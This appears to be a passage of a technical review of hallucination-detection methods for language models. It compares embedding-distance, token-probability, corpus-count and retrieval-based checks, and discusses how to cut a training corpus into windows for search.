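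The advantage also depended on training with similar questions. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined method on other datasets, its quality on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below sequence probability. On MMLU it fell only to 0.681. Quality fell less with a different way of combining the two scores, which remained slightly better than sequence probability on TruthfulQA, at 0.283.

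A filter for long answers would have to judge each claim separately. In text written by Mistral 7B, the distance method separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the claim's probability. A more elaborate probability score reached 0.716, and adding distance raised that to 0.750. This added 5% to 8% to the computation needed to write the answer, whereas methods that need several answers added more than 300%.

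### Nearest good translations

Among these detectors, the one most similar to the neighbourhood check comes from machine translation. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that retrieves the nearest good examples and flags a translation if they are too far away. It compares the model's attention patterns rather than the text. An attention pattern is how much weight the model gave each word of the source sentence while translating it. In a hallucinated translation, much of that weight often falls on a few irrelevant tokens, such as the full stop.

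They stored the patterns of 250,000 translations that an automatic metric had rated highly. For each new translation, the detector considers up to 1,000 stored patterns from translations of similar length and averages the distances to the nearest four. The distance is the amount of weight that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, multiplied by how far it would move.

Guerreiro and colleagues tested distance scores on 3,415 German-to-English translations that people had checked for hallucinations. They also tested LaBSE, an encoder trained to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, by comparing each source sentence with its translation.

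| Score | AUROC | False alarms when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.834 | 59% |
| Distance to nearest good patterns | 0.842 | 48% |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.917 | 27% |

The nearest-neighbour score was slightly better than token probability overall, and much better at detecting translations that keep repeating the same phrase (0.878 against 0.711). It was worse at detecting translations completely unrelated to the source, where token probability scored 0.956 and LaBSE 0.989.

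The translation errors LaBSE detected are far less subtle than the hallucinations in HaluEval and HaluBench, where embeddings failed. A translation unrelated to its source resembles Sinha's swapped answers, which embeddings also detected easily. A fluent translation with one wrong date would be harder to detect.

### Distance to the next-best token

A method presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, needs no stored examples. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use the last step of the language model, which compares the hidden state with a weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, and the highest score marks the most likely token. Their main detector estimates how far the hidden state would have to move before another token overtook the leader:

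$$D(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c) \cdot z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)\right|}{\|w_{\hat{c}} - w_c\|}$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state, $\hat{c}$ is the leading token, $c$ is a rival, and $w$ and $b$ are each token's weight vector and constant. The numerator is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores. If "Riyadh" outscores "Jeddah" by 2 and their weight vectors are 4 apart, the distance is 0.5. The detector averages this distance over the strongest rivals, adjusts for the length of the hidden state, and then averages over the whole answer. A short distance is a sign of a possible hallucination.

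A simpler version measures the angle between the hidden state and the leading token's weight vector. Both versions use the model's prediction. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Angle | Distance to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA (common sense) | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K (maths) | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
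| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA (algebra) | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

The new scores beat both baselines in every comparison, though sometimes by modest margins. On TruthfulQA, the angle reached 0.682, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with answers of only a few tokens. Semantic entropy was calculated from only three answers per question, and it suits short factual answers better than chains of reasoning, which can differ greatly and all be valid.

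The original method for images uses the average hidden state of the training data as a reference point. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible to compute over a language model's full corpus, so they derive a substitute from the model's weights, without using any data. In the one comparison where they instead used the average hidden state from CSQA's training questions, the angle score's AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity.

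### Which vectors carry a signal

Sentence embeddings can contain information about errors, but finding it requires labels. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, gave ten small models 200 prompts about recurring events, 150 times each. They kept the prompts that a model answered correctly only some of the time. For a given prompt, the embeddings of correct answers were generally closer together than those of false ones.

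The distances overlapped too much to classify answers directly. But with 30 to 50 labelled answers, Ricco and colleagues could find the direction in the embedding space that best separated true from false, then classify the remaining answers with an F1 score above 90%. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers caught.) This method couldn't filter answers to new questions, because someone would first have to label dozens of answers to each one.

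Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, look instead at how embeddings change from one token to the next. They fit one predictor to true text and another to hallucinated text, then classify a new answer by which one predicts it more accurately. The strongest components of the embeddings barely differed between true and false answers from HaluEval, so they had to use the sequence of embeddings. They report that their method matches or beats methods that require generating repeated answers or searching documents. But they fitted and tested the predictors on separate parts of the same dataset each time, so style may have helped detection here too.

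Hidden states are more promising than sentence embeddings because the model computes them as it generates each token, so they can reflect its uncertainty about that token. Averaging them over a whole answer loses much of this information. These results give the least support to a neighbourhood check that uses a separate encoder, unlabelled text and plain distance.

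## What happens when outputs are looked up in the training corpus?

Looking outputs up in the training corpus helps catch some hallucinations. But the studies that have tried it either count exact words and names or have a trained model read the retrieved passages. None uses embedding distance itself as the score.

Some models have the index that a neighbourhood check needs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, embedded the whole training corpus of their model Steerling-8B, about 11 billion chunks of text, so that users can see training text similar to an output. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an index of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and reports that the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell as the index grew. A distance limit tuned on a small sample of a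 corpus would therefore be too lenient for the full corpus. Neither project used the distances to detect false answers.

### Counting exact word sequences

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the wording of questions and answers occurs in RedPajama, a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list, so a program can count them without reading the whole corpus.

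The answers came from two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both trained on RedPajama. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open without a supporting passage, but for CoQA they were given a passage that contained the answer.

The simplest score is the average corpus count of all the short token sequences in a question, which can hide the rare ones. In one example, the question is who wrote the Communist Manifesto, "Published on Feb 21, 1848". The word "Manifesto", which is three tokens long, occurs about 1.6 million times in the corpus, while "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times, so the date hardly affects the average. Zhang and colleagues also counted key phrases such as "Communist Manifesto" and tried a score based on how predictable each token is from the few before it.

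On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the counts for the question alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA they had no measurable relation to correctness, perhaps because the model could find the answer in the passage. The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better than any count.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the counts add anything to that probability. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows results for a single cutoff on the probability and for decision trees, which apply several cutoffs in turn. The spreads are standard deviations over five random splits of the data.

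| Questions | Single cutoff, probability | Tree, probability | Tree, probability and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.552 ± 0.089 | 0.733 ± 0.066 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

On TriviaQA, accuracy rises from 0.762 to 0.781, but more than half of this gain comes from replacing the cutoff with a tree. The counts add only 0.008, much less than the spread.

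The rise from 0.642 to 0.733 on NQ-Open is larger but is based on very little data. The published averages are consistent with a test set of 33 answers per split. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the training data 200 times, only 6% of the test answers got the same verdict from every tree with the counts included, and none did without them. A more lenient definition of a right answer gave steadier results, with accuracy rising from 0.509 ± 0.045 to 0.652 ± 0.023. The counts probably help on these questions, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

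Answers that were very common in the corpus were often wrong, though among the less frequent answers, a higher count did go with being right. Some of the very common answers were pieces of the prompt's formatting. The prompt included a few sample questions, each introduced by "Q:", and when asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model just wrote another "Q:". This string is common in the corpus, but it doesn't answer the question. One of the trees isolated a cluster of such outputs by their counts, so part of the gain on NQ-Open may come from catching formatting failures, which a much simpler rule could also catch.

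Exact matching also often finds nothing, even for short sequences. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token ones occur nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Even an ordinary phrase like "asked king to send him" is missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts ignore paraphrases. An embedding search would find those, so it might still improve on their modest results.

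### Checking whether two names occur together

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides when a language model should stop and look something up in Wikipedia. To decide, the system counts names, rather than all the wording, in the 4 trillion tokens that the OLMo-2 models were trained on.

In the first stage, before the model writes anything, the system picks out the named entities in the question and averages their counts in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it fetches three Wikipedia passages and adds them to the prompt.

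The second stage follows each sentence that the model writes. A small language model breaks the sentence into claims that link two things, such as "Beowulf & Grendel", "directed by" and "Sturla Gunnarsson". For each pair of names $h$ and $t$, the system counts the windows of the corpus, normally 1,000 tokens long, that contain both:

$$\text{cooc}(h,t) = \#\{\text{windows that contain both } h \text{ and } t\}$$

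If the count is zero for any pair in the sentence, the system searches Wikipedia for the first name and the relation, then has the model rewrite the sentence. The search leaves out the second name because the model may have made it up. The count ignores the relation because people can word it in many ways, such as "employed by" or "worked at", whereas names vary less.

One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare in the corpus, so the first stage triggered a search, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then wrote that his mother was Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur together in the corpus, so the second stage searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model corrected the name to Małgorzata Braunek. The neighbourhood check could easily have missed this error, for the same reason as DeepSeek-V3's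 invented birthdays.

Min and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The other systems compared include some that always search once before answering and some that search when the model's internal signals suggest uncertainty.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best rival | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best rival | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
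|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

For the OLMo-2 models, the gains ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points. The sentence check contributed more than the question check. For the smallest OLMo-2 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the sentence check and by 2.5 without the question check.

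The searches improved accuracy on both obscure and common subjects. Compared with the same model without searches, accuracy rose by 10 points on questions whose names never occur in the corpus, and by nearly 17 points on those whose names occur more than 5,000 times on average. This is encouraging because most of OLMo-7B's errors in the test by Liu, Wang and colleagues were about common facts, and frequency alone missed them. Even when two names are each common, they may never occur together.

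These figures measure answers after they have been corrected using Wikipedia. A filter only withholds answers, so its value depends on how many false sentences it flags and how many true ones it flags by mistake.

Min and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers from each set of questions and used another language model to mark the hallucinated sentences. The sentence check had flagged 95 of the 183 hallucinated sentences on HotpotQA (52%) and 95 of the 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA (47%). The sample contains only wrong answers, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

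A claim that links two names is suspicious if they never occur together in 4 trillion tokens, but it can still be false if they do, because names appear together for many reasons. Dante and Marie Curie surely share a page somewhere, perhaps in a list of famous Europeans, so the check would accept the claim that they were born in the same city. Wrong relations of this kind made up 68% of the check's misses on HotpotQA and 59% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

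Min and colleagues tried to reduce these misses by also searching for the two names joined by the relation, as an exact phrase. This raised the share of hallucinated sentences flagged to 81% and 77%, and the accuracy of the final answers by 2.4 and 2.1 points. But the system also ran 39% more searches on HotpotQA and 51% more on 2WikiMultihopQA. Many true claims never appear in that exact wording, so a filter using this rule would probably withhold many correct answers.

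Even the basic check can raise false alarms when the corpus uses another name for the same thing, such as "NYC" for "New York City". It also can't verify events that happened after the corpus was collected. Min and colleagues accept these errors because an unnecessary search does little harm, but a filter would discard a good answer with each false alarm.

Window length made little difference to accuracy. In a separate run with the smallest OLMo-2 model, Min and colleagues varied it from 50 to 2,000 tokens, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 31.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 35.8% to 35.1% on HotpotQA. Shorter windows led to more searches, since fewer pairs of names occur within 50 tokens of each other. An embedding check may be more sensitive to window length, because a longer window changes the embedding itself as well as the chance that the window contains both names.

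### Using another model's corpus

The other four models in the table have undisclosed training data, so Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in, and it worked almost as well. The average gain over the best competing method was 8.4 points for the OLMo-2 models and 6.5 for the others, though the GPT models were compared with fewer methods because some need access to a model's internals.

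Min and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between large corpora, which draw on many of the same web pages, encyclopedias and books. That is plausible, but the counts may also work because a claim linking two names is doubtful if no web page in a huge collection mentions them together. In that case the corpus serves as a very large reference work, and it matters little whether the model trained on it. Repeating the test with counts from Wikipedia alone would help to separate the two explanations.

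### Letting a model read the nearest passages

The study closest to the neighbourhood check searches a training corpus by embedding. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, built a system called RETAIN around Pythia-12B, an older open model whose training corpus has about 207 billion tokens. The system has three parts:

- The retriever embeds the question and finds the ten nearest chunks of the training corpus.
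- The answerability classifier, a copy of Pythia trained for this task, reads each chunk and judges whether it contains enough information to answer the question.
- The responder, also a trained copy of Pythia, answers using the first chunk that passes. If none passes, RETAIN replies "I don't know".

RETAIN has no distance limit. The retriever returns ten chunks even if all of them are far away, and a very close chunk can still fail, because embedding distance only selects the candidates and a trained reader makes the decision. The search also runs before there is an answer, so RETAIN checks whether the corpus covers the question, not whether it supports a particular output.

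To test this, Kusuma and colleagues had to know which trivia questions could be answered from the corpus. They first searched it for documents that contained both the answer and the main names in the question. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether any of up to 100 of these documents gave enough information to answer the question. If none did, the researchers searched by embedding and had Llama judge the ten nearest chunks. They counted a question as unanswerable only if both searches failed. Llama agreed with human judges on 82.8% of a sample, while the humans agreed with one another on 89.5%.

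The main score combines precision $P$, the share of attempted answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of answerable questions that the system gets right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table, which gives the score as a percentage, shows what each part of RETAIN contributes.

| Retriever | Answerability classifier | Trained responder | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 30.78 |
| Yes | No | No | 39.99 |
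| Yes | Yes | No | 46.55 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 19.72 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 58.57 |

Adding nearby training text to the prompt alone raised the score from 30.78 to 39.99. The classifier raised it to 46.55 and the trained responder to 58.57. Without the classifier, however, the responder scored only 19.72, which is worse than Pythia with no retrieval. The responder was trained on chunks that contained the answer, so it treated every chunk as relevant, but being among the nearest was not enough to make a chunk trustworthy.

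The score is a weaker measure of whether RETAIN declines the right questions, because only 594 of the 11,266 test questions (about 5%) are unanswerable. A system could score well without ever recognising one. RETAIN's precision of 62.82% and recall of 54.86% imply that it attempted about 9,320 questions and got about 3,460 of them wrong. Even if it attempted all 594 unanswerable questions, at least 2,870 of its errors were on questions that the corpus could answer. Some of these may be right answers in different wording, since the score requires an exact match. RETAIN also declined about 1,950 questions, of which at least 1,350 were answerable.

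RETAIN declined to answer 87.63% of a separate set of 930 questions that even people can't answer, more than any rival method. But a filter also has to handle questions with well-documented answers, and the corpus seldom lacks those answers. Kusuma and colleagues applied an older definition, which treats a question as unanswerable if the model doesn't get it right every time. The corpus contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions classed as unanswerable this way, almost exactly the same share as for the whole test set, so missing documents explain few of these failures.

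### Keyword search or embedding search

RETAIN's score rises to 68.28 if the retriever always finds a passage that states the answer, so the score depends heavily on the quality of the search. Researchers have studied this problem as fact tracing, which is finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. Their usual baseline is BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the language model.

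The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), on which a perfect search scores 1. If the highest-ranked correct passage is first in the list for one question and fourth for another, the reciprocal ranks are 1 and 0.25, and the MRR is 0.625.

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark for this task, using Wikipedia sentences already labelled with the facts they state. BM25 reached an MRR of 0.776, compared with 0.643 for the language model's hidden states and 0.624 for a gradient-based method that estimates how much each example changed the model during training. BM25 scored highest even though the other two methods had the advantage of ranking only a short list that already included every correct sentence. Hidden states from the first layer worked better than those from later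 layers, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the hidden-state method's success came from matching words.

The ranking was different for invented facts about things with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". BM25 had fewer shared words to match and scored 0.877, while hidden states scored 0.996 and gradients scored 1.

Hidden states may be a poor test of embedding search, because a language model doesn't learn them for search. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used Gecko, an encoder built for search, to look for passages that state each of 5,415 facts. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then C4, their model's entire 160-billion-token training corpus.

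| Method | Wikipedia sentences, MRR | C4, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Best gradient method | 0.365 | 0.338 |

The encoder, Gecko, did slightly better on single sentences, and BM25 did slightly better on whole web passages. On C4, BM25 ranked a correct passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and Gecko did so for 82.6%.

Later tests also mostly favour keyword search. On a set of 6,708 training examples, *DATE-LM* (2025) reports an MRR of 0.797 for BM25 and 0.547 for the hidden states of a small Llama model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark that lists passages for a set of facts. When BM25 selected as many passages as the benchmark lists, it found on average 76% of the listed passages for each fact. Min and colleagues also got their best results with BM25 when the system searched Wikipedia.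 Accuracy was 32.7% with BM25 and as low as 27.5% with two dense encoders in its place.

These tests suit keyword search because the facts are about named things, and the query usually contains the names. Exact matching does worse when the names change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes searches for the source of program code after somebody has renamed its variables. Exact matching worked well for snippets of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell at least 30 points behind another method, because each new name interrupts the match. A text filter would probably do best with both kinds of search, followed by a model that reads the results.

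The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most. Chang and colleagues took one further training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the fact increased. Passages from BM25 raised it by 0.83 percentage points and those from Gecko by 0.54, compared with 2.11 for the gradient method. Many of the influential passages only made a guess more likely, for example by associating a first name with a nationality. Explaining why a model gave an answer may therefore require different passages from verifying the answer.

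Chang and colleagues also examined 1,592 questions where their model's answer had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, the corpus contained a passage that stated the model's answer, and many of those answers turned out to be right. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key listed only "comedian". A passage that actually states an answer can therefore be good evidence for it.

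### What users see

Some users can already compare a chatbot's answers with its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of the institute's OLMo models. The tool highlights parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

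OLMoTrace finds the longest strings in the answer that also appear in the training data. It keeps the strings with the rarest words, about 23 strings for a 458-token answer, and retrieves up to ten training documents for each. It uses BM25 to rank these documents by relevance to the whole conversation, and highlights strings more brightly when their documents are more relevant. When OLMo stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for example, a user could open a matching web page, read the context and judge whether the site was reliable.

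Users of the tool have to make that judgement themselves. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents are not supporting evidence or citations for the answer, and that words can mislead out of context. Another language model rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so even the best match is often only loosely related.

Highlights can also mislead because OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the joined string may never occur in the training data. Suppose the corpus contains "Dante was born in" and "was born in Warsaw", but never "Dante was born in Warsaw". OLMoTrace could then highlight the full string, although no matching document is about Dante being born in Warsaw. The 2026 study uses a modified version that joins two matches only if the combined string also occurs in the corpus.

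### Training text or a trusted reference

A trusted reference, such as an encyclopedia or a medical textbook, seems better than the training corpus for filtering out false answers. A corpus search shows what the model could have learned, including other people's mistakes. A good reference contains fewer mistakes, and its editors can update it after the model is trained. It is also far smaller, and anyone can use it with any model. QuCo-RAG uses the training corpus to decide when to search, but Wikipedia to find the answer.

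The best opposing evidence comes from Kusuma and colleagues, who replaced RETAIN's retriever with one that always supplied a document chosen in advance for each answerable question. The score was 60.61 with the documents that come with the TriviaQA questions and 68.28 with documents from Pythia's training corpus. They conclude that a model makes better use of text it has already seen.

That may be true, but the comparison favoured the training documents in two other ways. Llama had already judged that each of them gave enough information to answer the question, whereas TriviaQA's compilers gathered their documents automatically. The responder was also trained on chunks of the training corpus, so it may have been better at reading that kind of text. A fairer test would put both sets of documents through the same judge and train the responder on both. Even that test would show which text helps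 a model to answer, while a filter needs the text that best exposes a false answer.

Outside sources don't always help either. When Min and colleagues let GPT-4.1 use its built-in web search, its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 54.7% to 42.9%, a drop they attribute partly to noisy results. However, the open web is not a trusted reference and has many of the same faults as a training corpus.

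A training corpus covers more subjects than an encyclopedia, which has no entry for most people, products and local events. A filter that relied on an encyclopedia would have to either reject true statements about those subjects or let every statement about them through. If no passage in 4 trillion tokens links two names, that is useful evidence against a claim that connects them, though finding such a passage proves little. It would be sensible to check a claim against a reference work first and use the corpus only if the reference doesn't cover it.

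## How should the text be cut into windows?

A training corpus or reference work has to be cut into windows before the check can search it. Kazanskii and Kasianov left open how long the windows should be and how far apart they should start (the stride). The stride can mostly be worked out by counting. The right length is harder to settle because it depends on the encoder and the kind of question, and most of the evidence comes from research on search rather than hallucination detection.

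### Counting windows

A text of $T$ tokens, cut into windows of $w$ tokens with a stride of $s$, gives

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{T - w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 \approx \frac{T}{s}$$

windows. The stride determines the count, and the window length hardly affects it. A million tokens give about a million windows at a stride of one token, but only about 3,900 at a stride of 256.

The danger of a long stride is that it cuts statements in two. Suppose a statement has $m$ tokens and starts at position $p$. A window that starts at position $k$ contains the whole statement if it starts no later than the statement does and ends no earlier:

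$$p - (w - m) \leq k \leq p$$

That leaves $w - m + 1$ suitable starting positions in a row. Windows start at every $s$-th position, so one of them always falls in this range if $s$ is at most $w - m + 1$. With a longer stride, some statements fall between windows. If statements are equally likely to start anywhere, the share that fits whole inside some window is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{w - m + 1}{s}\right)$$

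A 40-token statement fits whole in a 256-token window from 217 starting positions. Windows that don't overlap have a stride of 256, so they keep 217/256, or 85%, of such statements whole. A stride of 217 keeps all of them whole but produces 18% more windows. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

| Window length | 40-token statements kept whole without overlap | Longest stride that keeps all | Windows per million tokens at that stride |
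|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39% | 25 | 40,000 |
| 128 | 70% | 89 | 11,200 |
| 256 | 85% | 217 | 4,600 |
| 512 | 92% | 473 | 2,100 |

Losing 15% of statements is not serious for common facts. If three unrelated documents state a fact, the chance that boundaries cut all three statements is about 0.4%, compared with 15% if only one document states it. The check is already likely to reject rare true facts by mistake, so the extra windows seem worth having.

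*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a hallucination detector that splits a model's output into claims. A limit of 60 tokens per claim covered almost all cases without cutting sentences unnaturally, so 60 is a realistic value for $m$, although statements in training text may be longer or shorter. The longest safe stride for 256-token windows is then 197.

### What a one-token stride could still add

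With 256-token windows and 40-token statements, a one-token stride keeps no more statements whole than a stride of 217. It could still provide a better-placed window, because 217 different windows would contain each statement and the check could use whichever is nearest to the answer. If the statement ends a paragraph about Riyadh and the next paragraph is about football, the best window probably ends where the first paragraph does. But at any stride, a window that contains the whole statement also contains 216 tokens of other text.

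A stride of 64 tokens gets most of the benefit of a stride of 1, with one sixty-fourth as many windows. Some stored window will start within 32 tokens of the ideal position, so it will share at least 224 of its 256 tokens with the ideal window. How much the other tokens, at most 32, would change the embedding depends on the encoder and would have to be tested.

A one-token stride would also make the neighbour count N almost meaningless. On images, each neighbour was a separate picture, but here a single passage could supply dozens of neighbours because consecutive windows are nearly identical. If windows overlap, N should therefore count distinct documents rather than windows.

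Tests of search systems have found little benefit from overlap. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens between consecutive windows increased the amount of text to embed by 10% to 26%. With a fixed limit on the amount of retrieved text, these overlaps reduced the share of relevant evidence found in English by 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points, probably because duplicated text counted towards the limit. In Chinese, the share fell by 0.9 and 0 points. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports a gain from overlap for extremely short windows, but those windows still did much worse than longer ones.

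### Why length pulls both ways

The longer the window, the less each fact in it contributes to the embedding. Many encoders produce an embedding by averaging one vector per token, so in a 256-token window, a 40-token statement makes up 16% of the average and a two-token date less than 1%.

As a rough illustration, suppose the vectors for the statement and the text around it have equal length and are at right angles, meaning the two have nothing in common. The distance between the statement alone and a window containing it would be 0.14 for a 64-token window and 0.82 for a 256-token window. These distances would be smaller in real text, because neighbouring sentences usually share a subject.

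Short windows, however, can leave out who or what a sentence is about. An example in *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows both this problem and the problem with long windows. A passage states that "the tower" leaned at 5.5 degrees before restoration work and now leans at about 3.99 degrees, and that its top is 3.9 metres from the centre. An answer that wrongly gives the current angle as 5.5 degrees would be close to this passage, which contains that number. Cutting the passage into sentences removes some of the irrelevant detail, but the sentence with the angles doesn't mention Pisa.

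*Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) measured the second problem using the first three sentences of a Wikipedia article about Berlin. The similarity between the word "Berlin" and the first sentence, which names the city, was 0.85. It was 0.71 for the second sentence, which refers to Berlin as "it", and 0.75 for the third, which uses "the city".

The length of the query matters too. If the check embeds a 15-token claim by itself, even a window that contains the claim word for word may be fairly far from it because of the window's other text. A distance limit loose enough to accept that window would also accept windows that are merely about the same subject.

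Storing windows about as long as the claims would reduce the difference in length between them. Another option is to add the question and the rest of the answer to the query, although any error in the claim would then have less effect on the query's embedding. An encoder trained to match short questions with longer passages might also handle the difference better, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

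### Single facts as units

Chen and colleagues indexed English Wikipedia separately as passages of up to 100 words, as sentences, and as propositions. A proposition is a single fact rewritten to make sense alone, such as "The Leaning Tower of Pisa now leans at about 3.99 degrees." They then searched for passages that answer questions. The last three columns show how often one of the top five passages contained the answer, averaged over five sets of questions.

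| Unit | Number of units | Average words | SimCSE | Contriever | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 41 million | 58.5 | 34.3% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| Sentence | 114 million | 21.0 | 40.9% | 47.3% | 66.7% |
| Proposition | 257 million | 11.2 | 46.3% | 52.7% | 68.0% |

Cutting the text into propositions improved results by about 10 to 12 points for SimCSE and Contriever, which were trained on unlabelled text, but by only 1.6 to 2.8 points for GTR and three other encoders, which were trained on questions paired with passages. The gains were largest for questions about rarely mentioned people and things, which language models also tend to get wrong.

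Producing propositions takes a lot of compute, however, because a language model has to rewrite the whole corpus. The resulting index has six times as many units as the passage index and about 19% more words, since each proposition repeats the names needed to understand it. Any mistakes the model makes in rewriting would also be indexed as if they were training text.

Later tests of propositions have been less favourable. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that splitting text into propositions often failed completely or produced poor output. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* that simple splitting worked better than splitting guided by a language model for searches across a collection. Even in searches within single books, propositions scored slightly lower than ordinary paragraphs, at 0.469 against 0.488 on a measure that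 rewards ranking relevant results near the top.

### Which length finds the right passage?

Experiments on window length mostly measure whether a search ranks the right passage above others for the same question. A filter instead compares the distances of different answers with a single threshold, so true answers must be closer to the training text than false ones. A window length that finds the right passage may still not separate true answers from false ones, because a true answer and its false variant would often retrieve the same passage.

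*Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (Bhat, Rudat and colleagues, 2025) tested non-overlapping windows of 64 to 1,024 tokens on six sets of questions with two encoders, Stella and Snowflake. For four of these sets, the table shows how often the top result was the right window.

| Questions | Average answer, tokens | Stella, 64 | Stella, 256 | Stella, 1,024 | Snowflake, 64 | Snowflake, 256 | Snowflake, 1,024 |
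|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 3.9 | 64.2% | 56.6% | 38.6% | 60.9% | 53.9% | 42.9% |
| Natural Questions | 6.8 | 17.2% | 32.3% | 34.9% | 15.0% | 26.3% | 47.7% |
| COVID-QA (medical papers) | 11.1 | 52.1% | 42.4% | 30.8% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| TechQA (technical support) | 46.9 | 4.9% | 40.0% | 61.9% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 71.5% |

Short windows suit SQuAD, whose answers are mostly names and other brief facts, but long windows work better on Natural Questions, which also has short answers. On COVID-QA, one of the two encoders, Stella and Snowflake, does better with short windows and the other with long ones. Bhat and colleagues describe Stella as the encoder that benefits from long windows, but in their figures Snowflake does better than Stella at 1,024 tokens on five of the six datasets.

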